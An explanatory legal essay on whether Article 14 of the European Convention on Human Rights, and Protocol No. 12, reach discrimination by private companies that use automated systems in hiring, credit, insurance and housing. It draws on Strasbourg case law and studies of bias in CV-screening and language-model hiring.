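# Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Discrimination by Companies Using Automated Systems

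## Article 14, the two European legal systems and automated decisions

Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits discrimination in the way people enjoy the Convention's other rights, such as respect for private life or the protection of property. The Convention is a treaty that binds the 46 states that have joined it, but not companies. Companies use software to decide, or help decide, who gets an interview, a loan or an insurance policy, and the software sometimes treats one group worse than another. Whether Article 14 helps the people affected depends on how far a state's duties under it extend to dealings between private parties.

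In a hypothetical case, a private company in an EU country advertises an office job and receives several hundred applications. A system bought from a software firm extracts each applicant's qualifications and work history, scores them against the advertisement and ranks the applicants. The company's recruiters read only the CVs at the top. One woman meets every requirement in the advertisement, but the system ranks her far down the list, and she gets an automatic rejection without anyone opening her CV. She suspects that the system scores women below comparable men, but she has not seen her own score or anyone else's.

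Software of this kind is common. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) reports that CV matching began as an experiment and that high-volume recruitment now depends on it. Under EU technology law, the software firm is the provider, because it developed the system and put it on the market, and the employer is the deployer, because it uses the system in its own business. The woman's possible opponents are therefore the employer, the provider, and the state whose laws let this happen. Which of them can she sue, and under what law?

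### What Article 14 protects

Article 14 of the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950) requires states to secure "the enjoyment of the rights and freedoms set forth in this Convention" without discrimination. The grounds it lists begin with sex and race, and also include language, religion, political opinion, social origin, property and birth. The list is not exhaustive, as it also includes "other status".

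Sex is the first ground on the list, so the woman can easily name one. Her difficulty is the phrase about enjoying Convention rights. Article 14 has "no independent existence", according to the *Guide on Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a handbook by the staff of the European Court of Human Rights, which sits in Strasbourg and hears complaints under the Convention (the Strasbourg Court). The judges always read Article 14 together with another article, and it is not a general right to equal treatment.

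Since a 1968 judgment on language rules in Belgian schools, the Strasbourg Court has accepted that a state can violate Article 14 without violating any other article of the Convention. The facts need only fall within the ambit of another right, which is wider than the right itself. For example, a state may have no duty under the Convention to offer a certain benefit, but it can still breach Article 14 by offering the benefit only to men. *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025) is therefore too narrow in describing Article 14 as usable whenever someone has breached one of the Convention's other rights. The Court has applied Article 14 to employment several times on this basis, although no article of the Convention grants a right to a job. A later treaty, Protocol No. 12, removes the need for a link to another Convention right, but only for the states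 that have ratified it.

### The Council of Europe and the European Union

Europe has two legal systems that protect people from discrimination, one under the Council of Europe and one under the EU. They are easy to confuse, so the Council of Europe keeps a web page on the subject, *Do not get confused*. The Council of Europe is not part of the EU. Its members include all EU countries as well as the United Kingdom, Turkey and Switzerland.

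| | Convention system | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Council of Europe, founded in 1949, 46 member states | European Union, 27 member states |
| Main texts | The Convention and its protocols | The EU treaties, the Charter of Fundamental Rights, regulations and directives |
| Court | Strasbourg Court | Court of Justice, in Luxembourg |
| Whom the rules bind | States | Member states and EU institutions; companies too, under regulations and some treaty and Charter articles |
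| Who can complain | Anyone who claims that a state has violated their Convention rights, once the national courts have ruled | People sue in their national court, which can put questions to the Court of Justice |
| What a judgment can do | Declare a violation and make the state pay compensation | Settle what EU law means; the national court then decides the case and can make the company pay |

The woman could complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg only about her state. According to the Court's booklet *Questions & Answers*, it cannot deal with complaints against "private institutions, such as commercial companies". She would first have to take her case to the highest national court that could hear it, then apply to Strasbourg within four months of the final decision. If she won, the Court would declare a violation and could award her money, which the Convention calls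 "just satisfaction". It cannot overrule the national judgment or annul a national law. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers or their representatives, would then supervise the state's response to the judgment and press for wider change. Sometimes the state has to amend its legislation, according to the Court's *The ECHR in 50 questions*. The employer is not a party to the Strasbourg case, so even if she won, its decision to reject her would stand and it would pay nothing.

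A rejected job applicant who relies on EU law would sue the employer in a national court. She could not sue in Luxembourg, because individuals cannot bring cases directly to the Court of Justice, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Can I bring my case to the Court of Justice* explains. If the national judge were unsure what EU law requires, the judge could pause the case and send a question to Luxembourg, and would then apply the answer to the dispute. The Copenhagen law professor Morten Broberg points out that the reasoning behind such an answer binds every national court, not just the one that asked. A ruling in one applicant's case can therefore change the legal position of employers across the EU.

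EU rules bind companies in different ways. A regulation applies to them directly. A directive requires member states to achieve a certain result through their own legislation, so an employer normally has to follow the resulting national law. The EU's ban on sex discrimination in recruitment works this way. Article 21 of the Charter, the EU's own bill of rights, forbids discrimination on a longer list of grounds than Article 14 names, and the additions include age, disability and sexual orientation. The Charter applies mainly to EU institutions and member states, but the Court of Justice has held that parts of it also bind private parties.

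The two systems overlap. The European Commission explains that Charter rights that stem from the Convention have the same meaning and scope as the Convention rights. National courts have to apply the Convention as well as EU law, so the judge who hears the woman's claim against her employer may have to consider both.

### Direct and indirect horizontal effect

Lawyers call a dispute between a person and the state vertical, and a dispute between private parties horizontal. A rule has direct horizontal effect when a person can rely on the rule itself in court against another private party.

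*Horizontal direct effect of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the EU* (Prechal, 2020) discusses the classic example, the Court of Justice's 1976 judgment in *Defrenne II*. Gabrielle Defrenne, a flight attendant, sued the Belgian airline Sabena because it had paid her less than men who did the same work. The treaty article on equal pay was addressed to the member states and placed no express duty on employers. But the Court held that the prohibition of pay discrimination was mandatory and extended to "contracts between individuals", so Defrenne could use it against the airline. The article is still in force under another number, but it concerns pay and does not help someone the company never hired.

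Lawyers disagree about where direct effect ends and indirect effect begins. Sometimes a court uses a fundamental right only to set aside a national law that one party was relying on, without deriving a new duty from the right. Many private lawyers class this as indirect effect. Prechal counts it as direct, on the ground that the parties' rights and obligations change either way.

With indirect horizontal effect, the rule still binds only the state, but the state's duties change the law that governs private parties. One example centred on Article 14 is *Ghaidan v. Godin-Mendoza* (2004), decided by the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. Hugh Wallwyn-James rented a basement flat in London and lived there with his partner, Juan Godin-Mendoza, until Wallwyn-James died in 2001. The landlord, Ahmad Ghaidan, sued to get the flat back. Under the Rent Act 1977, a person who had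 lived with the tenant "as his or her wife or husband" took over the tenancy on protected terms. An earlier decision had limited those words to opposite-sex couples, so a same-sex partner could get only a weaker tenancy, usually with a higher rent and less protection from eviction.

Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion, reasoned that the Convention does not oblige a state to give tenants' survivors any security, but once Parliament had chosen to do so, it could not leave out same-sex couples without a good reason, and he found none. As previously interpreted, the Rent Act therefore violated Article 14 together with Article 8, which protects private life and the home. The Human Rights Act 1998, a British statute, requires courts to read all legislation compatibly with the Convention "so far as it is possible to do so", so the judges read the Rent Act as covering same-sex partners, and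 the landlord, Ghaidan, lost. Article 14 changed the meaning of the statute on which his claim to the flat depended, but it imposed no duty on him.

To give fundamental rights effect between private parties, courts can reinterpret a statute, read open-ended concepts of private law, such as good faith, in the light of those rights, or hold that the state has a positive obligation to protect people from one another. Each method needs existing law that the court can interpret or apply. Lord Nicholls accepted that even under the Human Rights Act, judges may not give a statute a meaning that contradicts one of its fundamental features.

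### How an automated system comes to disadvantage a group

So far the woman has only a suspicion. A system can disadvantage women even if nobody at the employer or the provider intends it and the applicants' sex doesn't appear anywhere in the data.

The best-known cause is past data. Many systems learn from old applications and their outcomes, which the provider supplies, by finding patterns that separate the successful applications from the rest. Xenidis explains that if stereotypes about women skewed a company's earlier hiring, a system that learns from those decisions can reproduce the skew.

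Developers also have to choose what the system should predict. Personnel databases don't record who is a "good employee", so developers choose something they can measure. If an employer measures quality by length of service, the system will give lower scores to people who resemble former staff who left to look after children, and most of those people will be women.

Deleting the applicant's sex from the file does not solve either problem, because other details, called proxies, correlate with sex. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found that language models estimated higher salaries for the same work history when the CV used stereotypically male wording such as "technical lead" rather than stereotypically female wording such as "people manager". This effect was separate from that of the name and pronouns.

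Error rates can also differ between groups, often because the system was trained on fewer examples of one group, and a low overall error rate can hide the difference. Suppose 800 qualified men and 200 qualified women apply, and the system wrongly rejects 5% of the men and 20% of the women. It rejects only 8% of qualified applicants overall, but it rejects qualified women at four times the rate of qualified men.

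Software can discriminate without learning from data. A hand-written rule that discards every CV with a gap of more than a year will probably remove more mothers than fathers. The problem also arises in the public sector. The Austrian employment agency developed a prototype to predict jobseekers' prospects. According to Xenidis, the prototype discriminated against single mothers and people with a migration background, among others.

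Hiring software can work against men as well as women. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave language models pairs of invented candidates who differed only in name and asked whether to invite each one to a phone interview. They compared men and women on 13 models, with 48,048 pairs for each. Only the oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and the other two showed no gap.

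Keita and colleagues got a different result with five older models. They made matched versions of 2,484 CVs that differed in names, pronouns and descriptive wording, and the average salary estimate was higher for the male versions in every comparison, by roughly 1% to 3%. The results are compatible because one study changed only the name and measured interview invitations, while the other also changed the wording and measured salary estimates. A system could invite slightly more women and still estimate lower salaries for them. Neither study tested a commercial ranking product trained on one employer's past hires, where the influence of old decisions is the greatest worry. The woman's suspicion may be right, but she would need evidence about this particular system.

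### Whom the woman can sue

If she can get that evidence, her best option is a claim against the employer, mainly under national equality law, which in EU countries must meet the standard of the EU's equality directives. EU data protection law and the EU's AI Act add duties that bind companies directly. A claim against the software firm is harder because she never applied to it for anything and may not know its name.

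Article 14 gives her no claim against either company. It affects them only through the state, while most of the rules that apply to them directly come from EU and national law. It could help her in a national court, if the judge has to interpret employment law in the light of it, as the House of Lords did with the Rent Act. It could also help her later, if the national courts leave her without protection and she complains in Strasbourg that the state failed to protect her from discrimination by a private employer. In either case she would first have to show that a rejected job application falls within the ambit of some Convention right.

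## Which disadvantages fall within Article 14

Article 14 covers the woman's rejection only if it falls within the ambit of another Convention right. The Convention contains no right to a job, a loan or a rented flat, so her lawyer has to link the rejection closely enough to a right it does contain.

### Rights that a state grants voluntarily

In the Belgian linguistic case, which led to the 1968 judgment on language rules in schools, the Belgian government first argued, as the European Court of Human Rights recorded, that a state could not violate Article 14 without also violating another article. This reading of Article 14's link to other rights would have made it useless, because anyone who could use it would already have won under the other article.

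The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the Court did, disagreed. In its view, a state that chooses to act in a field that touches a Convention right must do so without discrimination, even if it was free not to act at all. The Commission called this duty "conditional" and gave the example of appeal courts. Article 6 guarantees a fair trial but does not oblige a state to set up courts of appeal, so a country with a single level of courts complies with it.

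The Court adopted the example of appeal courts. A state that has such courts cannot, without a legitimate reason, deny some people an appeal that it allows others in the same type of case. Those denied an appeal have a claim under Article 14 read with Article 6, even though the Convention does not guarantee them one.

Later cases applied the idea widely. Article 8, on private and family life, does not require states to offer parental leave, but a state that offers it to mothers has to justify refusing it to fathers. The European Court of Human Rights, in its guide to Article 14, also lists adoption by a single gay person, citizenship and many welfare benefits. The benefits are covered through Article 1 of Protocol No. 1, which protects property. The Court has worded the required link to another article in several ways, and the loosest wording requires only that the matter not fall completely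 outside that article. Gerards, in *Protocol No. 12 to the European Convention on Human Rights*, observes that the Court's broad reading of the other rights has made tying Article 14 to them less restrictive.

Because Article 14 depends on another article, the Court may also decline to examine a discrimination complaint if it finds a breach of the other article taken alone, unless unequal treatment is a fundamental aspect of the case. An applicant can therefore win without getting a ruling on discrimination.

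In all these examples, the state withheld something it had created. But when a company refuses someone a job, the state neither offered the job nor refused it, so it is responsible for the refusal only if it had a duty to protect the applicant.

### When work is part of private life

The woman's most useful precedent is *Sidabras and Džiautas v. Lithuania* (2004). The two applicants had served in the KGB, the Soviet security service, and later worked as a tax inspector and a prosecutor. A Lithuanian law that took effect in 1999 barred former KGB officers from public posts and, for ten years, from much of the private sector. They could not practise as lawyers or notaries, teach, or work for banks, security firms or communications companies. Their complaint under Articles 8 and 14 concerned only the private-sector jobs.

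The government replied that Article 8 gives nobody a right to keep a job or choose a profession. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the Convention does not guarantee access to a particular profession, but held that a ban covering so many private-sector jobs affects private life, because people form many of their relationships at work. The ban also made it hard for the two men to earn a living and publicly marked them as former KGB officers. The case therefore fell within the ambit of Article 8, and the Court found by five votes to two that Lithuania had violated Article 14 read with Article 8. Lithuania had to pay each man €7,000 in damages.

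The two dissenting judges did not dispute that the ban had affected private life, and both would have found a breach of Article 8 taken alone. Judge Loucaides thought former KGB officers were not in a comparable position to other Lithuanians. Judge Thomassen argued that Article 14 could not cover access to particular professions, because the Convention does not guarantee a free choice of profession. Thomassen's argument would also count against the woman, but the majority did not accept it.

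Still, her case is much weaker than theirs, because Parliament had barred the two men from whole sectors for a decade, whereas one employer has rejected her for one job.

In *Denisov v. Ukraine* (2018), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, the Court's most senior formation, set out when an employment dispute counts as a matter of private life. Ukraine had removed the president of the Kyiv Administrative Court of Appeal from that position for alleged management failings, though he remained an ordinary judge there. He complained that the removal had harmed his private life by damaging his career, reputation and income.

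The European Court of Human Rights has distinguished two ways an employment dispute can fall within Article 8. Under the reason-based approach, a dispute qualifies because the employer acted on something in the person's private life. For instance, the British armed forces discharged service members for being gay, and Turkey dismissed a judge after proceedings that examined her relationships, clothes and make-up. The Court has also applied this approach to non-state employers, in cases where employees lost their jobs over an extramarital affair or for living with a new partner after a separation.

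The consequence-based approach applies when the reasons for a decision had nothing to do with private life. The court then looks at the decision's effects on the person's "inner circle" (especially through loss of money), on their chances to form relationships, and on their reputation. These effects must be "very serious", and the person has to prove them by comparing life before and after the decision. The person must also have given the national courts a chance to consider these effects before raising them in Strasbourg.

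The Ukrainian judge failed this test. He had lost some salary but produced no evidence that his household had suffered. He kept the same colleagues, and nobody had questioned his ability as a judge. The Court declared his Article 8 complaint inadmissible, though he won a separate complaint about the impartiality of the bodies that handled his case.

His complaint concerned Article 8 alone. Since the ambit of Article 8 is wider than the right itself, someone who narrowly misses the threshold might still be able to use Article 14. Relying on this would be risky, because even in the Lithuanian case, which did depend on the ambit, the Court stressed that the ban had affected the men's working lives "to a significant degree".

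Challenges to dismissals continue to succeed under Article 8. In *Shevchuk v. Ukraine* (June 2026), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach because the interpretation of the rules behind a dismissal had not been clear and foreseeable enough.

### When a private business refuses a customer

In October 2008 Marc Glaisen, who is paraplegic, went alone to the Pathé Rialto cinema in Geneva to see *Vinyan*, which no other cinema in the city was showing. Wheelchair users could not get into or out of the auditoria without help, and staff turned him away under the operating company's safety instructions before he could buy a ticket or ask other filmgoers to help him. He sued the company for 5,000 Swiss francs and lost at all three levels of the Swiss courts.

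Swiss law forbids private service providers to discriminate against disabled people, but the Federal Supreme Court read the ban as covering only "particularly shocking" treatment, such as a restaurant owner turning disabled people away for fear of putting off other guests. It found the cinema's worries about an emergency evacuation understandable.

Glaisen then complained to the European Court of Human Rights under Article 14, together with Article 8 and with Article 10, which includes the right to receive information. In *Glaisen v. Switzerland* (2019), a majority of the judges declared the complaint inadmissible because it fell outside Articles 8 and 10. Article 8 covers lack of access to a building such as a cinema only in exceptional cases, where it interferes with someone's personal development or relationships. The majority accepted that going to the cinema might give Glaisen contact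 with other people as well as a film, but other cinemas of the same company were accessible to him, and only 10–12% of films ran solely at the Rialto.

The reasoning is not very convincing. The Court said that the facts need only fall within the ambit of another article, but then asked whether Article 8 gives a right to see a specific film at a specific cinema. Article 14 can apply even where the other article gives no such right. Article 6, for example, gives no right to an appeal court, but Article 14 still applies to access to one where it exists. The judges also relied on the state's broad margin of appreciation and on the quality of the Swiss courts' reasons. Both normally matter only after a court has found that Article 14 applies, when it asks whether the state can justify the difference in treatment.

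In *Glaisen v. Switzerland*, a commentary on the blog Strasbourg Observers, Ventura (2019) accused the Court of once again giving up on reasonable accommodation, meaning adjustments that let disabled people take part. Glaisen had asked for less, only that the company stop refusing him without a valid reason, and not that it rebuild the cinema or provide staff to carry him. His case closely resembles a refusal by software, since a rejected borrower or tenant also wants the business to stop relying on a bad reason.

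The European Court of Human Rights (2022) has since shown the limits of the decision in *Arnar Helgi Lárusson v. Iceland*, where it found that the facts did fall within the ambit of private life. The applicant, a wheelchair user, could not get into public cultural and social buildings in his town. A summary of the judgment on the legal research site Lexploria lists the differences from *Glaisen*: the municipality owned or ran the buildings, the applicant had named a small number of them and explained how each affected his life, and the case did not concern just one of several similar private venues. A customer who is refused by one company but can still use its competitors is much closer to *Glaisen*.

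### Six automated decisions

No Strasbourg judgment settles whether any of the six decisions below falls within Article 14 when a private company's software makes it, so the assessments are based on the most similar cases.

| Decision | Right that might be engaged | Does it fall within the ambit? |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection for a job | Private life (Article 8) | Arguable, but unsettled for a single rejection |
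| Dismissal | Private life (Article 8) | Fairly secure if the reason concerns private life; otherwise only with proof of very serious effects |
| Refusal of credit | Property (Article 1 of Protocol No. 1) or private life | Probably not |
| Insurance price | Property (Article 1 of Protocol No. 1) | Probably not, though compulsory insurance is a better case |
| Refusal of a tenancy | Home and private life (Article 8) | Arguable, without a clear precedent |
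| Who sees a job advertisement | Information (Article 10) or private life | Very doubtful |

**Rejection for a job.** The woman's complaint would be weak if it rested only on the consequences of the rejection. Her life is much the same as before, and other employers may still hire her. The Court has accepted complaints from people shut out of an entire profession, such as a foreigner whom Greece would not let sit the bar exams, but that is far more serious than one rejection. If most employers in her field bought the same system and it ranked her low everywhere, the effect might approach that of the Lithuanian ban, although no legislature had ordered it.

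She has a better argument if she relies on the reason for the rejection. In *Emel Boyraz v. Turkey* (2014), a woman lost her post as a security officer with a state electricity company because of her sex, and the Court chose to examine the case under Article 14 with Article 8 even though the officer had not relied on Article 8. If the hiring system marked the rejected candidate down for years spent raising children, she could also argue that it penalised a choice about family life. But she would have to find out what lowered her score, and the company that rejected her is not state-owned, as the Turkish employer was.

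**Dismissal.** A dismissed employee can show a court more harm than a rejected applicant can, because she has lost an income, colleagues and perhaps a reputation. The cases on affairs and new partners show that the employer need not be the state. If a warehouse worker is dismissed because software flags her as unreliable for often taking leave to care for a sick child, the reason concerns her family life, and she has a fairly strong argument that Article 8 applies. If the software flags her only for slow packing, she must prove that the dismissal had very serious effects on her private life. If it picks out trade union members, they can rely on Article 11, which protects freedom of association, without proving anything about private life.

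**Credit.** The property article protects what people already have, and sometimes a legitimate expectation with a basis in law, but it doesn't give anyone a right to acquire property. Welfare cases fall within it because the applicant would have been legally entitled to the benefit but for the discriminatory condition, whereas hardly any borrower is legally entitled to a loan. The alternative is the right to private life, for which the best precedent is an Italian case where entry in a bankruptcy register brought legal restrictions on a woman's work and civil rights. A credit blacklist that every lender consults might have comparable effects in practice, but one bank's refusal would not.

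A higher insurance premium arguably falls within the property article, Article 1 of Protocol No. 1, because it costs the customer money, and money is property. But the customer agreed to the price and could have gone to another insurer, which weakens the argument. The argument is stronger for insurance that the law requires, such as car insurance, because the state has made the payment a condition of driving. Even then, the insurer sets the price, and bringing that within the property article would extend the case law.

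**Tenancy.** Article 8 protects a person's existing home but does not oblige a landlord or the state to provide one. In *Karner v. Austria* (2003), for example, a man wanted to stay in the flat he had shared with his late partner, as Godin-Mendoza did in London. A prospective tenant whom a screening system rejects has never lived in the flat. However, housing matters far more to private life than a film does, and the ambit of Article 8 extends beyond the right itself. A person whom landlords repeatedly reject because of their ethnic origin would have a much stronger case than someone who misses out on one flat.

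**Job advertisements.** A platform may show an engineering vacancy mostly to men. The women who never see it lose information, but Article 10 chiefly protects against official interference with information that someone else wants to pass on, and the Court refused to apply it when Glaisen was denied entry to a cinema. Missing one advertisement is also far below the level of harm that the Court requires under Article 8, and most of these women will not know that they missed anything.

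### Does profiling always fall within Article 8?

A lawyer could try to avoid these difficulties by starting from the data instead of the job or the loan. The argument runs as follows:

1. Article 8 covers the processing of personal data, because information about a person is part of their private life.
2. Profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or likely behaviour, always processes personal data.
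3. The facts of every profiling case therefore fall within the ambit of Article 8.
4. Article 14 applies whenever the facts fall within the ambit of another Convention right.
5. Article 14 therefore applies to all profiling, whatever the company uses it to decide.

*Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) gives some support for this. A private company monitored an employee's messages at work and then dismissed him. The Court brought the case within Article 8 because of the monitoring, so he did not have to prove that losing his job had seriously harmed his private life. Perhaps the rejection of a CV could also fall within Article 8 because of how the company handled the applicant's information.

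The first premise is too broad, however. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), on fingerprints and DNA profiles in police files, the Court considered the nature of the records, the context in which the authorities had made them, how the records were used and what the results might be. A profile that a company assembles from someone's browsing history without their knowledge would probably pass such a test. A CV is a harder case, because the applicant sent it to the employer to be evaluated. The case is easier if the software infers something the applicant did not disclose, such as a pregnancy.

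The Court's treatment of police identity checks also counts against an automatic rule. An officer who checks someone's papers handles personal information, but according to the European Court of Human Rights' guide, such a check does not always fall within Article 8. An applicant may have an arguable claim if, for example, the police stopped only the applicant, or only people with the same characteristics, and no other ground for the check was apparent. The Court asks for these details even when the state is acting, so it seems unlikely to ask for fewer when a company does the profiling.

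The second premise is true by definition, but it limits the argument to profiling. An employer who advertises a vacancy only on a website with mostly male readers needs no data about any individual reader, but women still miss the advertisement.

Another objection is that even if Article 8 covers the processing, this does not help a woman whom the system rejects. The system handles men's and women's CVs in the same way and keeps both equally confidential. On this view, she has lost an interview but has not suffered discrimination in the enjoyment of her rights over her data. A decent reply is that the system's score is itself new information about her, so if the system scores her lower because she is a woman, the unequal treatment happens within the processing. This reply works well for scores and rankings, but less well where the software only delivers a decision that people took on other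 grounds.

The objection most likely to sway judges is that the argument would turn Article 14 into a general ban on discrimination in commercial life, because companies now process personal data in nearly every sale, application and contract. Governments understood Article 14 more narrowly. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Protocol No. 12* (2000), participants at a 1990 conference on the Convention saw little scope for the Court to expand Article 14 further, because of its link to the other rights. That was one reason for drafting Protocol No. 12, which many states have not joined. The Court might hesitate to impose a similar ban on those states through an argument about data processing.

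Article 14 therefore does not always apply, but there is a quite strong argument that it applies when a company secretly collects data, infers sensitive facts or builds a detailed profile, and then treats people worse on that basis. The European Court of Human Rights has yet to rule on this argument. Its *Article 14 and Article 1 of Protocol No. 12*, a running list of new discrimination cases, includes several on racial profiling by police but none since November 2022 on profiling by a company's software.

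### Protocol No. 12

These arguments are unnecessary where Protocol No. 12 applies. The Protocol opened for signature in November 2000 and took effect in April 2005. Article 1(1) requires states to secure "the enjoyment of any right set forth by law" without discrimination, on the same open list of grounds as Article 14. Article 1(2) prohibits discrimination "by any public authority" on those grounds. Discrimination has the same meaning as in Article 14, so the Protocol changes only the scope of the prohibition.

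The explanatory report, which government experts prepared along with the Protocol, describes four categories of case that the new article adds. They are discrimination:

- in the enjoyment of a right that national law specifically grants to an individual;
- in the enjoyment of a right that one can infer from a clear duty of a public authority under national law;
- by a public authority that is using its discretion, for example in granting subsidies;
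- by any other act or omission of a public authority, such as the way police officers control a riot.

The first category looks promising for the woman because EU countries must forbid sex discrimination in recruitment, so national law gives her a right to fair treatment as an applicant. Under Article 14, a national ban on discrimination is not enough, because the case must still come within another Convention article, as the Court found in Glaisen. Under the Protocol, she could rely on the national law directly.

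She would still be complaining about a private employer, whereas the Council of Europe report describes the Protocol's main purpose as stopping states from discriminating. The report rejects a general duty to prevent or remedy all discrimination between private persons, but leaves room for a duty where national law has a clear gap or where the failure to protect people is especially clear-cut and grave. At most, such a duty would cover relations in the public sphere that the law normally regulates, and not purely private matters. The examples given are "arbitrary denial of access to work", access to restaurants, and services that private businesses offer to the public, such as medical care, water and electricity.

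Hiring for an office job fits these examples, and bank loans and insurance probably do too. But an EU country that already bans sex discrimination in recruitment would deny that its law has a clear gap. The woman would have to show that the ban is worthless in practice against a system that nobody outside the company can inspect.

The Court's guide quotes the explanatory report as stating that the article "obliges the Parties to take measures to prevent discrimination", even between private persons. In the report, those words are part of a sentence about "the question to what extent" the article does this, so the guide makes the drafters' position seem firmer than it was. The report is also not an authoritative interpretation, so the Court must decide how far the obligation extends.

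The Court's cases under the Protocol have concerned the state's own rules and decisions, such as the Bosnian constitution's bar on Roma and Jewish citizens standing for the presidency, or different retirement ages for male and female civil servants in Romania. According to the guide, as of August 2025 the Court had not yet had the opportunity to apply the Protocol to private dealings of the kind the drafters mentioned. The Court's list of later cases, which runs to 24 November 2026, describes no such application. The listed case with the closest facts is *Ortega Ortega v. Spain* (December 2025), in which Spanish courts had upheld a woman's dismissal, allegedly in retaliation for winning a sex discrimination claim over her pay. Spain has ratified the Protocol, but the list's entry for the case does not mention the Protocol.

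Twenty of the 46 member states had ratified the Protocol by September 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (*Protocol No. 12 to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights*). Ten of them are EU countries: Croatia, Cyprus, Finland, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia and Spain. Germany, Italy, Belgium, Ireland and Norway have signed but not ratified. France, Poland, Sweden, Denmark, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have not signed. If the woman applied for the job in Amsterdam or Madrid, she could rely on the Protocol as well as on Article 14. In Berlin or Paris, she would have to persuade the court that her rejection falls within the ambit of Article 8.

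## What counts as discrimination under Article 14

Suppose the woman's complaint falls within the ambit of another Convention right, and the employer is a government ministry that ranks CVs with the same bought-in system. The state itself has then rejected her, so its duties to protect people from companies are not yet relevant. The remaining question is whether the rejection was discrimination.

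Article 14 does not define the word. Under the Strasbourg case law, a court would ask five questions about her case:

1. Did the ministry treat her differently from someone else?
2. Were she and that other person in relevantly similar situations?
3. Did the difference rest on an identifiable characteristic, or "status"?
4. Did the difference pursue a legitimate aim?
5. Was it proportionate to that aim?

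The woman has to show that she was treated differently from people in a similar situation because of her status. The ministry then has to show that the treatment had a legitimate aim and was proportionate. Courts group these questions in different ways. The UK Supreme Court, for example, counts four elements, starting with ambit and ending with objective justification.

### Different treatment of similar people

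The simplest case is a system that takes sex as an input and deducts points for women. This is direct discrimination, meaning less favourable treatment because of a protected ground. Judges can find that the ground was the reason even if the government denies it. In *E.B. v. France* (2008), the French government argued that the authorities had stopped a lesbian from adopting only because the child would lack a father figure. The European Court of Human Rights pointed out that French law let single women adopt, and found that the authorities had relied on her "lifestyle".

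Identical treatment can also be discrimination if people's situations differ significantly. Greece barred people with certain convictions from becoming chartered accountants, including a man convicted for refusing, on religious grounds, to wear military uniform. In *Thlimmenos v. Greece* (2000), the Court held that Greece should have distinguished him from other offenders. If the ministry's system deducts the same points for every two-year gap in a CV, the woman could argue that it should distinguish a gap spent caring for a baby from one spent travelling. A court might not extend *Thlimmenos* that far.

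She also needs a comparator, the person or group with whom the court compares her. The comparator need not be identical to her. According to *Fábián v. Hungary* (2017), whether they are similar enough depends on the purpose of the measure and its context, and judges should not pick out marginal details that would make the comparison artificial. The Court has treated men and women as comparable for parental leave, but it did not treat two sisters who lived together as comparable to a married couple for inheritance tax.

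A comparator is hard to identify when a score combines hundreds of variables. The ministry might say that the woman has none, because no man sent in the same CV. If a court accepted this, no applicant could show that a model without a random element treats similar people differently, because such a model always gives identical data the same score. The argument also treats whatever differences the model uses as relevant, which is what the woman disputes.

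*Fábián* suggests that it is better to start from the purpose of the ranking, which is to find people who can do the job. Her comparators are then the men who meet the requirements in the advertisement. The ministry could rescore her CV with a man's name and pronouns, much as Gao and colleagues changed the names of their invented candidates. This would show whether the name and pronouns alone change the score, but it would not detect proxies such as her career gap, which would be in both versions. To detect proxies, she has to compare how qualified women and qualified men score as groups.

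### What counts as a status

Article 14 lists sex, so the woman has a status it covers. People whom a system marks down for something not on the list must show that they have some "other status", and two British cases show how broad that term is.

*Carson and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2010) concerned British state pensions. The government raised them in line with prices for pensioners who lived in the United Kingdom or in a country with a reciprocal agreement, and froze them for everyone else. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that place of residence can be a status under Article 14, but the pensioners who brought the case lost because the Court did not consider them comparable to pensioners living in the United Kingdom.

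The European Court of Human Rights discusses status most fully in *Case of Clift v. the United Kingdom* (2010). Clift was serving a fixed prison sentence of more than fifteen years. In March 2002 the Parole Board recommended his release, but prisoners with fixed sentences of fifteen years or more also needed a minister's approval, unlike those serving shorter fixed sentences or indeterminate sentences. The House of Lords had unanimously held that the length of a sentence was not a status.

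The British government argued that "other status" in Article 14 covers only characteristics like those the article lists. The European Court of Human Rights replied that the list includes property, which is neither innate nor bound up with someone's personality. The Court had also already accepted military rank as an "other status", and by implication former service in the KGB.

The government's better argument was that a status must exist independently of the treatment complained of. Otherwise, it argued, any rule that treats groups differently would itself create the status needed to challenge it, and the word "status" would no longer limit who could bring a claim. The Court found no clear support for this requirement in its case law. It cited the case of a Slovak father whose paternity had been established by a court. He had won even though the distinction he relied on had no apparent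 relevance outside his complaint.

The Court kept one exception, from a case about Turkish parole rules for terrorism offences, where the law distinguished between types of offence rather than groups of people. But it said judges should interpret such exceptions narrowly and, in the case before it, found a violation of Article 14 together with Article 5, the right to liberty.

*Clift* left limits on who can rely on Article 14. The Court has refused to treat the length and nature of an employment contract as a status, and in *Shylina v. Ukraine* (2024) it refused to treat whether someone has an account with a state bank as one. It is hard to see why a fifteen-year sentence qualifies and a type of employment contract does not. National judges have the same difficulty. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Article 14 ECHR* discusses a British case in which the judge denied status to a claimant who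 had simply not met the statutory criteria, but admitted that the test was not "completely water-tight".

### Groups that only a model sees

A model may sort people by characteristics that no legislator considered. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) describes lenders that look at how fast a borrower scrolls through a website, Dutch insurers that charge more for flats with certain combinations of numbers and letters, and job applicants who do better if they apply through the Chrome browser instead of Safari. Some of the groups a model creates are easy to describe, such as dog owners or video gamers. Others consist of people whose clicks or mouse movements are similar in ways nobody can describe.

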